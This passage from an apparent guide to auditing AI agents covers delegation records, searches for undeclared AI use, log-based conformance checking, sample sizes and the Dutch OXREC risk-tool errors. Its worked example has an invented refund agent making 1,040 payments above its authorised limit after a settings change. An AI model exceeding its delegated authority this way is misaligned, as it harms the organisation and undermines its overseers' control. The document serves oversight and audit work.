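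ISACA's minimum record for an agent in live use also includes how the organisation will eventually remove the agent and its access, which the other designs cover only briefly. ISACA cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 383 IT and security professionals, in which fewer than 25% of organisations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. A security company commissioned the survey, so the figure may suit its business. ISACA's record does not include amounts of money or an expiry date, so it would not be enough for the refund agent.

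### Keeping the reasons

Buiting's design, the *Delegation Decision Artefact*, is a versioned record that includes the reasons for an agent's limits, which a list of current limits would leave out. It records what the agent may do, how the organisation monitors it, the purpose of the deployment, the assumptions about what the system can do, and the evidence behind the decision. Each later version adds what prompted the change, what the reviewers found and what they altered.

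Suppose Maas chose €100 because the retailer could afford to lose that much on a mistaken refund. If someone proposes raising the limit to €150 the following year, she can check whether that reason also supports the new figure. The saved reasons also help a reviewer spot the normalisation that Vaughan described.

Buiting also separates the outer boundary from what the organisation currently delegates. The retailer might decide that no agent will ever pay more than €500, and for now let this agent pay up to €100 on its own. Raising the agent's limit to €150 would be an ordinary revision, but raising it to €600 would reopen the more basic decision about the outer boundary.

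The evidence for the design is thin. Buiting developed it at the Dutch branch of CGI, an IT consultancy, and asked consultants there to assess it. Six answered a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their familiarity with AI agents at 4.8 on average, but the readiness of the company's processes to govern them at only 2.7 and clarity about who answers for decisions that nobody approved at 2.8. Three consultants attended a discussion, which covered a shortened version of the full model. They considered the problem real, and one said that a framework like this "should have been created three years ago", but they doubted that the company had what it needed to run such a scheme.

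Buiting also found that nobody at CGI was responsible for writing or approving specifications of delegated authority, or for monitoring agents against them. This is perhaps the most useful result, because a record needs people to maintain it, and CGI already had more AI governance than many companies. The thesis applied the idea to a planned system of four agents and found limits missing for each, but it doesn't include a completed record or a trial in live use. Six consultants recognised the problem, which is weak evidence that this record would solve it.

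The other designs are no better tested. Holmström's article is conceptual, ISACA offers professional advice, and the cases in IMDA's framework describe what companies did but don't measure whether better records reduced errors. Without such evidence, the main argument for precise records is that nobody can check vague ones.

### How much detail is right

Nobody can breach a rule that requires "appropriate oversight", so a vague record mostly protects the people who wrote it. A record can also be too detailed. If it includes the agent's full instructions, the names of all approvers and the current model version, part of it will be wrong within weeks. A reviewer will then find dozens of mismatches that don't matter, and staff will come to expect the record to be wrong.

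A detail belongs in the main record if changing it would require the owner to reconsider the delegation. Raising the limit to €150 would require this, but adding a name to the list of trained approvers wouldn't. Buiting makes the same distinction between changes that preserve authority and changes that alter it. The retailer can put the approvers' names, the model version and the agent's instructions in an annex that the technical team keeps up to date. The owner still has to accept a new model before the agent uses it, but nobody has to rewrite the main record.

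The agent's written instructions, or prompt, are a harder case. Holmström would have the organisation reapprove the delegation after a prompt change. IMDA would allow a lighter review for small prompt changes and keep the full review for new models or greater autonomy. Under Holmström's rule, a team that adjusts its prompt every week would need a new signature each time, and the signatures would soon mean very little.

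The better rule depends on how the organisation enforces its limits. If the payment service rejects unapproved refunds above €100, no prompt edit can raise that limit, but if the limit is only written in the prompt, any edit might change how much the agent can pay. IMDA advises organisations to build limits into software where they can. A retailer that does so can treat most prompt edits as routine, but should still log them because a new prompt could lead the agent to give more or larger refunds below €100.

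Holmström calls for a delegation record when the AI's output can become an action of the organisation without substantial rework by a person. An employee who asks a chatbot for ideas and rewrites the answer does not need the ten-field record. Billing support, insurance claims and the sorting of personnel cases do need a full record. For safety-critical work or irreversible legal and financial decisions, Holmström considers the record necessary but insufficient, and adds further testing and formal controls.

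## Finding the AI use that no record mentions

The retailer's register lists 31 AI uses, including the refund agent, whose record is precise enough for a reviewer to test line by line. But checking those entries covers only AI that someone has already declared. If the marketing team has been pasting customer complaints into a free chatbot since spring and no entry mentions it, all 31 entries could pass without the board learning about the chatbot.

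Warehouse auditors deal with this by testing the stock list in both directions. They pick items from the list and look for them on the shelves, then pick items from the shelves and look for them on the list. Only the second check can find goods that nobody recorded.

In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, the journalist Zou (2026) compared New York State's first inventory of its own AI with contract records and agencies' public statements. The inventory lists 19 programs at 13 of roughly 100 agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two AI tools but left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. According to contract records, the State Police and the homeland security department both use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats, but the inventory includes only the homeland security department's use.

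Some of these gaps may not be breaches. The inventory leaves out purely internal tools, and agencies may ask the state to withhold an entry for privacy or safety reasons. The state's criminal justice agency is missing because the technology office decided that none of the agency's products met the definition of AI. A reviewer therefore has to find the use first, then check whether the rules required anyone to list it.

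### Where to look

The reviewer needs to define one use before searching, or the counts from different sources won't be comparable. "One system doing one task for one team" works reasonably well as a definition. If finance and personnel both summarise documents with the same chatbot, that counts as two uses. The reviewer also needs to set a period for the search, such as the last 90 days.

| Source | What to look for | What it finds | What it misses |
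|---|---|---|---|
| Service accounts and keys | Accounts that programs use to log in, keys for AI providers, and outside apps that staff have let into their email or files | Automated work, including agents that can change data | Agents that run under an employee's own login |
| Network records | Connections from company computers to AI providers | Chatbots in the browser, including free ones | Phones on mobile data, home computers, and AI that staff reach through another vendor's product |
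| Expense and purchasing records | Contracts, card payments and staff expense claims | Paid tools that a team bought for itself | Free tools, and AI included in the price of other software |
| Settings of existing software | AI features that are switched on, and release notes since the last review | Features that arrived with an update | Features without a switch, or that the vendor doesn't call AI |
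| Code repositories | AI providers' software libraries, model names and instruction files for coding agents | Systems that staff built themselves | Scripts on laptops, and automations that staff built without code |
| Staff survey with an amnesty | Tasks that people do with AI | Personal accounts and phones, and what people use them for | Use that people hide, forget or don't recognise as AI |

A reviewer with little time should start with service accounts and keys, because the programs that use them can act without a person operating them. The reviewer asks the IT department for a list of every account that doesn't belong to a person, with the date of its last login and the name of whoever requested it. If an account has logged in recently but its requester has since left, the reviewer should look into it the same day.

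This search would have missed the AWS tool Kiro, which used an engineer's own permissions. Such agents look like people in the logs, but they often work faster than people can. If an employee's account changes 400 customer records in ten minutes at three in the morning, a program is probably using it.

Network records show that a computer contacted an AI provider, but usually not why. Two hundred connections from the payroll office could come from someone planning a holiday or someone uploading salary data. These records also track individual employees, which the law restricts in many countries, so the reviewer should get legal advice before using them. The reviewer should then start with totals per team and talk to the teams with high totals.

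For existing software, the reviewer can go through each product's settings with its administrator. Vendors add features between reviews, as Anthropic did when it merged its chat assistant with Cowork, so last year's findings are of little use. A feature that is switched on may also have no users, which the product's usage statistics can often show. Code searches similarly turn up abandoned experiments as well as live systems, so the reviewer has to check whether the code still runs.

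These sources contain little about contractors' use of AI. New York State's children's services office is absent from the inventory, although Zou notes that it had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train its caseworkers. In 2023, New York City's Department of Buildings told state auditors that it had no AI policies because it didn't use AI. But according to the local newspaper The Forum, it let the inspectors in its facade safety programme use AI tools to find defects and didn't require them to report it. The retailer should therefore ask its call centre, recruitment agency and accountants in writing which of its work they do with AI.

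### Asking staff

A survey is the only source in the table that can find AI use on a private phone, but it depends on people admitting to that use. "In the past four weeks, which of your tasks did you do with help from a tool that writes, summarises, translates or suggests decisions?" is a better question than "Do you use unauthorised AI tools?" To say yes to the second, an employee must know which tools the company has authorised and admit to breaking the rule. Follow-up questions can ask which tool it was, whose account it ran on, what data went in and what happened to the output.

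The survey should also give examples, because people disagree about what counts. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that tools for ranking grant applications or flagging cases for investigation may seem routine to an agency but could reasonably count as affecting the public. Without examples, agencies could read the same instructions differently, and so could two teams at the retailer.

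An amnesty is a written promise that nobody will be disciplined for past AI use they declare by a set date. It has to come from someone who can keep it, usually the head of personnel or the chief executive, because a reviewer can't bind an employee's manager. It should exclude fraud and deliberate harm, and it shouldn't promise that the use may continue, which is a separate decision covered in a later section. If the first people to come forward immediately lose their tools and get nothing in return, people will declare much less in next year's survey.

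Anonymous replies are probably more honest, but the reviewer can't follow them up. A workable compromise is to ask for the team, the task and the tool, but not the name. This doesn't protect anyone's identity in a team of two, so the reviewer needs to group small teams together.

### Estimating what both lists missed

The reviewer can estimate how much AI use is left to find by checking how much two separately made lists overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

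The retailer lists 48 uses from its system records (everything in the table except the survey) and 35 from the survey. Since 24 uses are on both lists, the lists contain 48 + 35 − 24 = 59 different uses. These include all 31 registered uses and 28 that nobody had registered.

The survey picked up 24 of the 48 uses in the system records, or half. If it also picked up half of everything else, then its 35 finds are half of all the AI use in the company, and the total is 70. In general, the estimate is the size of one list times the size of the other, divided by the overlap:

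48 × 35 / 24 = 70

About 11 uses are therefore missing from both lists. If 70 is right, the register covers fewer than half of the retailer's AI uses.

Going from "half of these" to "half of everything" assumes that the two lists are *independent*, meaning that a use in the system records is neither more nor less likely than any other to come up in the survey. This is usually false, because some uses are easy to find by any method and others are hard. A tool that a whole department uses on a company contract leaves many traces, and people mention it freely. Someone who secretly uses a free chatbot on a private phone leaves no trace in the company's systems and may well lie about it in the survey.

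That failure makes the estimate too low. The survey found 11 uses that the system records had missed. If the survey catches half of the uses missing from the records, there are 22 such uses, and the total is the 70 above (48 + 22). If it catches only a quarter, there are 44, and the total is 92. The retailer can't tell from its own figures which total is closer, so it should treat 70 as a cautious minimum.

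Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Suppose 8 of the 48 uses in the system records are overnight jobs that no employee would think to mention. The survey could not have found them, so the reviewer should leave them out of the calculation and add them back at the end. That gives 40 × 35 / 24, or about 58, plus 8, for a total of 66. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If the reviewer doesn't realize that "the writing assistant" in four survey replies is the product that IT lists under its brand name, the overlap drops from 24 to 20 and the estimate rises to 84.

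Even with independent lists and perfect matching, numbers this small leave a wide margin of error. A rough 95% range runs from 59, which the retailer has already found, to 80. The method also can't locate the missing uses or show whether they matter. Eleven people polishing their emails would be a minor problem, while a single undeclared system that screens job applicants could be a serious one. The estimate mainly helps the retailer decide whether to keep searching. If the overlap had been 34 instead of 24, the lists would have contained 49 different uses and the estimate would also have been about 49, so another month of searching would be hard to justify.

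### What auditors found in New York City

New York City has no independent list to compare with its own list of AI tools. A local law requires agencies to declare every year which machine-learning and predictive tools they use to make decisions that affect the public, or to help staff make them. The 2025 list has 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office cited the record number in his response to the state's auditors. But the list could have grown because agencies use more AI, because they report it better, or both, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

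The auditors work for the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, who audited the city's AI governance in 2023. His follow-up of 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out each of the audit's three recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reported. The city had set up a steering committee and begun a risk assessment process. But it still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). By law, the city should have had a new office to examine agencies' algorithms by June. City Hall said the budget included six positions for it, but had announced little else.

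In December 2025, the Comptroller published a separate audit of how the city enforces Local Law 144, which covers private employers. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

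The 17 are potential breaches, and several may belong to one company, so they don't show that half the companies broke the law. They include problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, and the way companies posted the results. The gap between one and 17 is better evidence about the first review than about the companies. The department didn't use its formal workbook for these checks or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

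All 32 companies had already published a bias audit. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that used a hiring tool but published no audit could not have been in the sample, so the comparison measures how well the city checked declared use and does not estimate undeclared use.

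The city relied mainly on complaints to find the employers who had posted nothing. The auditors tested this by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It may lack the resources, but a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most of the test calls never reached the department.

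The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators nobody has complained about. Those were the recommendations most likely to uncover undeclared use.

Employers can also stay off the list legally. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer who treats the tool's score as one of several equally weighted factors doesn't have to post anything. Somebody has to watch recruiters work to find out whether they really treat the score that way. An organisation with a similar threshold for its own register should keep a list of the tools it left out, with the reason for each.

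### The Dutch survey and the pull towards "low risk"

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) shows how much more AI use a direct question can find than a register. The court asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using, were trying out, or had tried out in the past five years. All of them answered, and they named 433 systems. The government's public register of algorithms contained 22 of these, or 5%.

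The 5% shows how little an outsider could learn from the register in 2024, but it doesn't give the share of organisations that broke a rule. Only 120 of the 433 systems were in use, and most of the others were experiments, either still running or finished. Not every system had to be in the register, and government policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to publish the high-impact ones.

The true number of systems may also have been higher than 433. The court relied on what the organisations reported and didn't check whether their answers were correct or complete. It excluded military and national security systems. It also excluded AI that civil servants used on their own initiative, the kind the retailer's amnesty is meant to reveal. Some organisations weren't sure whether they were using systems that European law was about to ban.

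The register has grown since then. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch interior ministry, reports 1,000 registered algorithms in September 2025, up from 675 in January. These totals can't be compared with the 433, because the register also includes local government and simpler algorithms that aren't AI. The minister responsible thought it was too early to make registration a legal duty. The number of entries doesn't show how complete the register is, but he did ask the government's central audit service to test that.

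The Netherlands Court of Audit also warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because European law imposes strict requirements on high-risk ones. The organisations rated 30 of their systems as high risk and most of the rest as minimal. Later reports are consistent with that warning but don't prove it. The education ministry, Ministerie van OCW, had identified no high-risk AI systems while part of its inventory was still unfinished. The finance ministry, Ministerie van Financiën, reported that the Tax Administration had no systems in the highest category and 84 in the next one down. According to Zou, California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, despite public controversy over several programs.

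A zero of this kind may be accurate. To test it, a reviewer can take a sample from the category just below the threshold, remove the labels, and have someone who didn't make the original decisions classify the systems again. If that person moves several of them above the threshold, the zero came from how the systems were labelled. The same test works on the retailer's 28 unregistered uses, where a team may have decided for itself that its tool was too small to declare.

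## Comparing the record with what the system did

Once the retailer knows which AI systems it has, a reviewer can compare each one with its delegation record. In 26 weeks, the refund agent handled 52,000 requests, of which 7,280 were above €100 and no higher than €500 and so needed a staff member's approval. In week 14, someone changed a setting in the payment service so that the agent could pay up to €150 on its own, and nobody changed the record. From then on, 80 refunds a week went out without the required approval, or 1,040 by the end of week 26. The reviewer doesn't know any of this yet and has to find it in five steps:

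1. Fix the version of the record that applied.
2. Check that the logs are complete.
3. Turn each clause of the record into a test.
4. Run each test on all cases where the logs allow it, and on a random sample where they don't.
5. Interview the people who do the work.

### The record and the logs

Before looking at any cases, the reviewer saves a dated copy of the record with its annexes and earlier versions. A case is a breach only if it broke the version in force on the day it happened. If the owner signed a new version in week 20, the reviewer tests weeks 1 to 19 against the old one. Otherwise, raising the limit to €150 in week 20 would also remove the earlier breaches from the review.

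A test can't find a payment that nobody logged, so the reviewer compares the log with a source that neither the agent nor its owner controls. Suppose the retailer's payment service lists 41,300 refunds from the agent's account, while the agent's log shows 41,180. The missing 120 may all come from one evening when the logging failed, or the agent may have a way to pay that bypasses the log. The reviewer needs to know which before going on. The reviewer can also compare the totals in euros, look for hours without entries, and make a small test refund to see whether it appears in the log.

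The log must also identify the system that did the work. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method called VET that ties an output to the agent's identity, configuration and run history. For the retailer, an account name and model version in every entry are probably enough, as long as nobody else uses the agent's account.

Gaps in the log can cause false alarms too. *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025) points out that a step that seems to be missing may have happened without being logged, or the description of the process may be wrong. For example, a clerk may have approved a refund by email. That is still a mismatch, because the record requires a logged approval, but it is less serious than a payment nobody approved.

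### From clauses to tests

A test specifies which data the reviewer will look at and what would count as a breach. These are some of the tests for the refund agent:

| Clause in the record | Test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above €100 and up to €500 need approval | Add up all refunds on each order, including delivery, and list every payment that took the total above €100 without an earlier approval | All cases |
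| At most €15,000 a day without approval | Add up the unapproved payments for each day | All days |
| No payment to an account under fraud review | List payments where the logged status at payment was "under review" | All cases |
| Only a model version that the owner has accepted | Compare the versions in the log with the owner's signed acceptances | All cases |
| Complaints and goodwill payments go to staff | Read the customer's messages and decide what the customer was asking for | Random sample |

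The first test has to add up the refunds because the log stores each one separately. A search for single payments above €100 would miss two €90 refunds on the same order. The last test requires someone to read and judge, so it covers only a sample. If no available data could show that the agent had broken a clause, the reviewer reports that as a fault in the record or the log.

### Authorised, permitted and used

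For each action, the reviewer compares the system's authority (from the record), its permissions (from the settings) and its actual use (from the logs). In this invented example, the comparison produces five different results:

| Action | Authorised | Permitted | Used | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay up to €100 without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Record and practice agree |
| Pay from €100.01 to €150 without approval | No | Since week 14 | 1,040 times | The agent exceeded its authority |
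| Change customer details | No | Yes | Never | The agent has a permission it shouldn't have |
| Write to the customer's ticket | Yes | No | Never | The agent can't do part of its job, or no longer needs to |
| Pay to a card not used for the purchase | No | No | 3 times | The agent has another way to pay, or the list of permissions is wrong |

Someone who compared the record only with the logs would miss the agent's permission to change customer details, because the agent has never used it. Finding this permission now lets the IT department remove it before it causes harm.

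Only three payments went to other cards, but they are worrying because the settings should have made them impossible. The reviewer needs the history of the settings as well as their current state. If someone raised the limit in week 14 and restored it in week 25, the current settings would look fine.

### Conformance checking

*Conformance checking* is a formal method for comparing rules with logs. It comes from process mining, the study of business processes through the data they leave behind. The computer scientist Wil van der Aalst did much to establish that field. The method requires a *process model*, which defines the permitted sequences of steps, and an *event log*, which lists the steps that took place. The *trace* of a case is its logged steps in order.

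An *alignment* matches a trace with the permitted sequence that fits it best. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains the three possible "moves" in an alignment. A synchronous move is a step that appears in both the trace and the model. A log move is a step in the trace that the model doesn't allow at that point, and a model move is a step that the model requires but the trace lacks.

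For a €130 refund, the retailer's model requires a request, a check of the return scan, a check of the fraud status, an approval and a payment. In week 15, the log for one such refund shows only four of these steps:

| Log | Request | Scan check | Fraud check | – | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Request | Scan check | Fraud check | Approval | Payment |
| **Move** | Synchronous | Synchronous | Synchronous | Model | Synchronous |

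Matches cost nothing and each mismatch usually costs one, according to *I Will Survive* (2022), so this alignment costs 1. *Fitness* converts the cost into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* divides the cost by the worst possible cost and subtracts the result from 1. In the worst case nothing matches, which gives four log moves and five model moves, or a cost of 9:

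fitness = 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89

*Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019) uses a simpler formula that divides the synchronous moves by all moves. The same refund then scores 4/5, or 0.80, so a fitness score means little unless the reviewer knows which formula produced it.

A step in the wrong place counts as two deviations. If the clerk approves the refund after the agent has paid it, the approval is missing where the model requires it and unexpected where it occurs. *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) notes that one trace can have many alignments. Here, treating the payment as the misplaced step would also give two deviations, so a reviewer can tell that the order was wrong but not whether the clerk was late or the agent was early.

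The list of mismatches is much more useful than the score for a whole log, which is an average over its traces and can be high even when there is a serious problem. If 2% of the refunds score 8/9 and the rest are perfect, the log scores 1 − 0.02 × 1/9, or about 0.998. A manager who reads that the agent was 99.8% compliant is unlikely to suspect that it made 1,040 payments without the required approval.

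Conformance checking can also miss the problem. *Declarative Guideline Conformance Checking of Clinical Treatments* (2022) points out that the standard form looks only at the order of steps and ignores times and amounts. The rules allow a €60 refund to go straight from the fraud check to the payment. A model without amounts has to allow this for every refund, so the unapproved €130 refund would get a perfect score of 1.

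A reviewer can check most clauses without an alignment, which can take a lot of computing power to find. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) lists two other approaches, rule checking and token replay, which moves markers through a diagram of the process to see where they get stuck. Rule checking is enough for a clause such as "no payment above €100 without an earlier approval". An alignment is more useful when a process has many steps whose order matters, such as an insurance claim that passes through several departments.

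### Why an agent's work is harder to align

In a fixed workflow, a designer decides the steps in advance. An AI agent chooses its steps as it works, so there may be no process model to compare them with. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes this as the main difference between ordinary process mining and the analysis of agents. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes an agent that received the same question about some code twice and reached the same correct answer through different steps. The refund agent might likewise check the fraud status before the return scan in one case and look up the order twice in another. A strict process model would flag this harmless variation, but one loose enough to allow it might also allow actions the retailer never wanted.

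An agent's steps often lack clear labels as well. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents write messages and instructions to other software in free text, so the checker has to work out what an action was for. If the log shows only that the agent "resolved the customer's complaint with a €40 payment", that could be a refund or a goodwill payment, which the agent isn't allowed to make. Both people and software can mislabel actions, so the reviewer should check some labels by hand.

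A sequence of steps can also break a rule even when each step looks fine on its own, as with the two €90 refunds. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) proposes summarising each stored run in a ledger that reviewers can check against many rules, including ones written later, without rereading the whole run each time. But a ledger written before anyone knew the rule may omit details the rule depends on, so the retailer should keep the original logs as well.

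Agents may be more predictable than this suggests. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduced agents' traces to compact diagrams of which step follows which, and used the diagrams to predict an agent's next step and its failures. A diagram like this could help the retailer notice that the agent's behaviour changed in week 14. It can't replace the record, though, because it doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do. If the retailer built the diagram from weeks 14 to 26, paying €130 without approval would look normal.

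The practical solution is to test a few important points and ignore most of the agent's other steps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* describes two tools that work roughly this way. AgentBoard scores an agent on intermediate goals that people defined in advance, and LlamaTouch checks whether an agent operating a phone reached the states essential to its task. For the refund agent, the essential point is the payment. If the total is above €100, an approval for the same order and amount must already exist when the agent issues the refund.

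### How many cases to check

The approval test covers all 52,000 requests, and a computer can run it in minutes. It lists 1,040 payments without approval, with none before week 14 and 80 in every week from then on. The sudden start suggests that someone changed a setting, and the settings history should show when and from which account. A later section covers whether the retailer should restore the €100 limit or accept €150.

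A reviewer who can't search the whole log has to take a sample and may well miss the problem. The 1,040 payments are 2% of all requests, so a random sample of 25 requests has about a 60% chance (0.98^25) of including none of them. For a sample of 59, the chance is still about 30%.

The number 59 comes from a common standard, which is to have at least a 95% chance of finding a breach if 5% of cases are breaches. With *n* random cases, the chance of finding none is 0.95^*n*, and the reviewer wants this to be no more than 0.05:

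0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = −2.996 / −0.0513 ≈ 58.4

The inequality changes direction because ln(0.95) is negative. Since a reviewer can't check 0.4 of a case, the answer rounds up to 59.

If a random sample of 59 cases contains no breaches, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 5%. This is because, if the rate were 5% or more, at least 95% of such samples would contain a breach. For the refund agent, a rate below 5% means fewer than 2,600 cases, so it could still have made 1,040 unapproved payments. Having 95% confidence also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%, because that probability depends on how likely breaches seemed before the review.

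Rarer breaches require much larger samples:

| Share of cases in breach | Number among 52,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,200 | 29 |
| 5% | 2,600 | 59 |
| 2% | 1,040 | 149 |
| 1% | 520 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 52 | 2,995 |

These figures are valid only if the reviewer picks cases at random from the whole period and recognises any breach in them. The calculation no longer applies if a team leader picks the cases, or if the reviewer finds a breach, draws another 59 cases and reports only the clean sample.

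Choosing the right group to sample from often helps more than checking more cases. The approval rule applies only to the 7,280 requests above €100 and up to €500, and one in seven of those went out without approval. A random sample of 25 from this group would miss the problem only about 2% of the time, far less often than a random sample of 59 from all requests. The reviewer can identify this group from the record before knowing that anything is wrong. This sample doesn't cover the other clauses, so the reviewer needs a separate sample for goodwill payments.

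Wolpers (2026), in *If You Can Facilitate a Retrospective, You Can Audit Your AI*, recommends a far smaller sample. In a regular meeting, the team examines three recent outputs from each AI workflow and traces them back to their sources. Three may be enough to reveal a fault that affects most outputs, and a short meeting is better than a thorough audit that never happens. But by the end of the period, 4% of the refund agent's cases were breaches, so three random cases would all be clean about 88% of the time. Three clean outputs are therefore very weak evidence that the agent kept to its limits.

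### When the calculation is wrong

A system can stay within all its limits and still calculate the wrong answer. The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service used such a system, called OXREC, for about seven years from 2018. Their staff advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, and they used OXREC to estimate how likely a person was to reoffend within one or two years. It rated the risk as low, medium or high based on 13 characteristics, such as age, education and drug use. In 2023 and 2024, staff used it about 43,500 times a year.

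The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate examined the tool in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which it published in February 2026. The inspectors found three faults in the software, all of them present since 2018:

- It applied the formula for detainees to people who were not detained, and the other way round.
- It treated people who had been detained for less than six months as not detained. For this group, the two faults happened to cancel each other out.
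- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in the estimate of general reoffending, although the published value was 0.571.

To find the faults, the inspectors read the program code and the design document and compared the calculation with the published research on OXREC. The version history showed how long the faults had been there. The inspectors then ran all possible combinations of inputs, more than 2.9 million, through both the published calculation and the probation service's version, and compared the resulting risk categories.

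| Risk category from the probation service's version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Public accounts of the error rate differ. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the English version of the inspectors' press release, reports a wrongly assessed risk in about a quarter of recommendations. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) gives 20%. The inspectors' report supports 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending, so the newspaper was closer, though it didn't mention that the two rates differ.

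None of these figures measures the share of advice that was wrong, because the simulation gave every combination of inputs equal weight, while some combinations are common among real people and others may never occur. Staff could also depart from the tool's rating. In the written parliamentary exchange *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen said it was impossible to establish afterwards whether the faults had changed anyone's advice, let alone a criminal justice decision.

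The 21% also includes more than software faults. The Dutch version leaves out migration background and severe mental illness, which the published calculation uses. The probation service left out migration background deliberately, to avoid discrimination. Part of the 21% therefore comes from comparing the system with the developer's design instead of with what the service had decided to use. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) attributes the whole 21% to software faults, which goes further than the inspectors' report. A reviewer who has settled which version of the record to compare against can separate deliberate changes from mistakes.

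According to the ministry's letter, the service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused OXREC on 12 February 2026. The inspectors had warned the service's management in July 2025.

A review of permissions would have found nothing wrong with OXREC, because the right people used the approved tool on the right cases. Reading hundreds of finished reports might not have helped, since a wrong percentage looks as plausible as a correct one. But recalculating a few cases from the published formula would probably have exposed the swap, because the tool's percentages were always wrong, even if rounding hid some of the errors. The service didn't have adequate software tests, and although it had the tool validated before introducing it, it never repeated the validation.

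The retailer's reviewer should therefore recalculate a few refunds from the original orders instead of relying on the amounts in the agent's log. Suppose the software compares the price of the goods with the €100 limit and adds the delivery charge afterwards. The agent would then pay €104 for a €98 item with €6 delivery without asking anyone. If the log stores only the €98, no test of the log will reveal the problem. The reviewer cannot recalculate the agent's judgements, such as whether a customer is asking for a refund or a goodwill payment. Instead, a clerk can decide a sample of these cases without seeing the agent's answers, and the reviewer can compare the clerk's decisions with the agent's.

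The data used in the calculation can also be wrong. In an example from Wolpers, a potential customer reads in an automated progress report that a security feature is already in use. Nobody has changed the code or the instructions, but the team has dropped the feature and left its old title in the task list. The reviewer can catch the error only by tracing the statement back to the task list and checking whether the entry is still true.

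### Asking the people who do the work

Interviews come last so that the reviewer can ask about specific findings. Asking the refunds team why approvals fell from 280 to 200 a week in week 14 is better than asking whether it approves every refund above €100, because the team will probably say yes and believe it. The team must have noticed the shorter queue, but may have thought that customers were returning fewer expensive goods. The person who maintains the payment settings may remember the change and the reason for it, which probably isn't in the settings history.

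The reviewer should talk to clerks as well as managers and ask them to demonstrate a recent case. Watching someone work for an hour can reveal habits that don't show up in the log, such as approvals by phone or shared logins.

In the OXREC investigation, the probation service's policy was that the tool should support staff and not replace their judgement. Their final assessment matched the tool's in 78% of cases, but that doesn't show whether they had followed the tool or reached the same view independently. The inspectors' interviews with five probation officers helped answer this. Some said the tool counted as much as their own assessment and that they had to think less because of it, or that it sometimes settled doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their assessment fully and could certainly disagree with the tool.

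Five interviews are too few to show how common either attitude was. But the training material also encouraged staff to rely on the tool, and staff heard in one podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The training therefore conflicted with the written policy on how much weight to give the tool, and the inspectors could not have found this conflict in the program code.

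If someone's account contradicts the log, the reviewer checks the data again. For example, a clerk may insist that she approved a refund when the log shows no approval. The reviewer then asks her for the email or message in which she approved it, compares its time with that of the payment, and looks for other approvals given the same way.

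## Testing whether human approval is a real check

In the 26 weeks under review, the refund agent sent 6,240 requests to staff for approval. Staff approved 6,178 and refused 62. The log records a name and time for each decision, so these refunds pass the approval test in the previous section. But the log can't show whether the approvers looked at what they were approving.

A *ceremonial control* is one that people perform and document but that would not change the outcome if something were wrong. A reviewer can start with figures from the log, but these can only give reason to suspect that approval has become ceremonial. To find out, the reviewer has to measure how many errors the approvers catch.

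### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

| Indicator | Why it may be a warning | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Staff approve whatever arrives | Nearly all the proposals are right | Measure the share of errors that staff catch |
| Time per case | A few seconds is too short to read the evidence | The case is simple, or the approver read it earlier on another screen | Time a careful colleague on similar cases and watch the approvers work |
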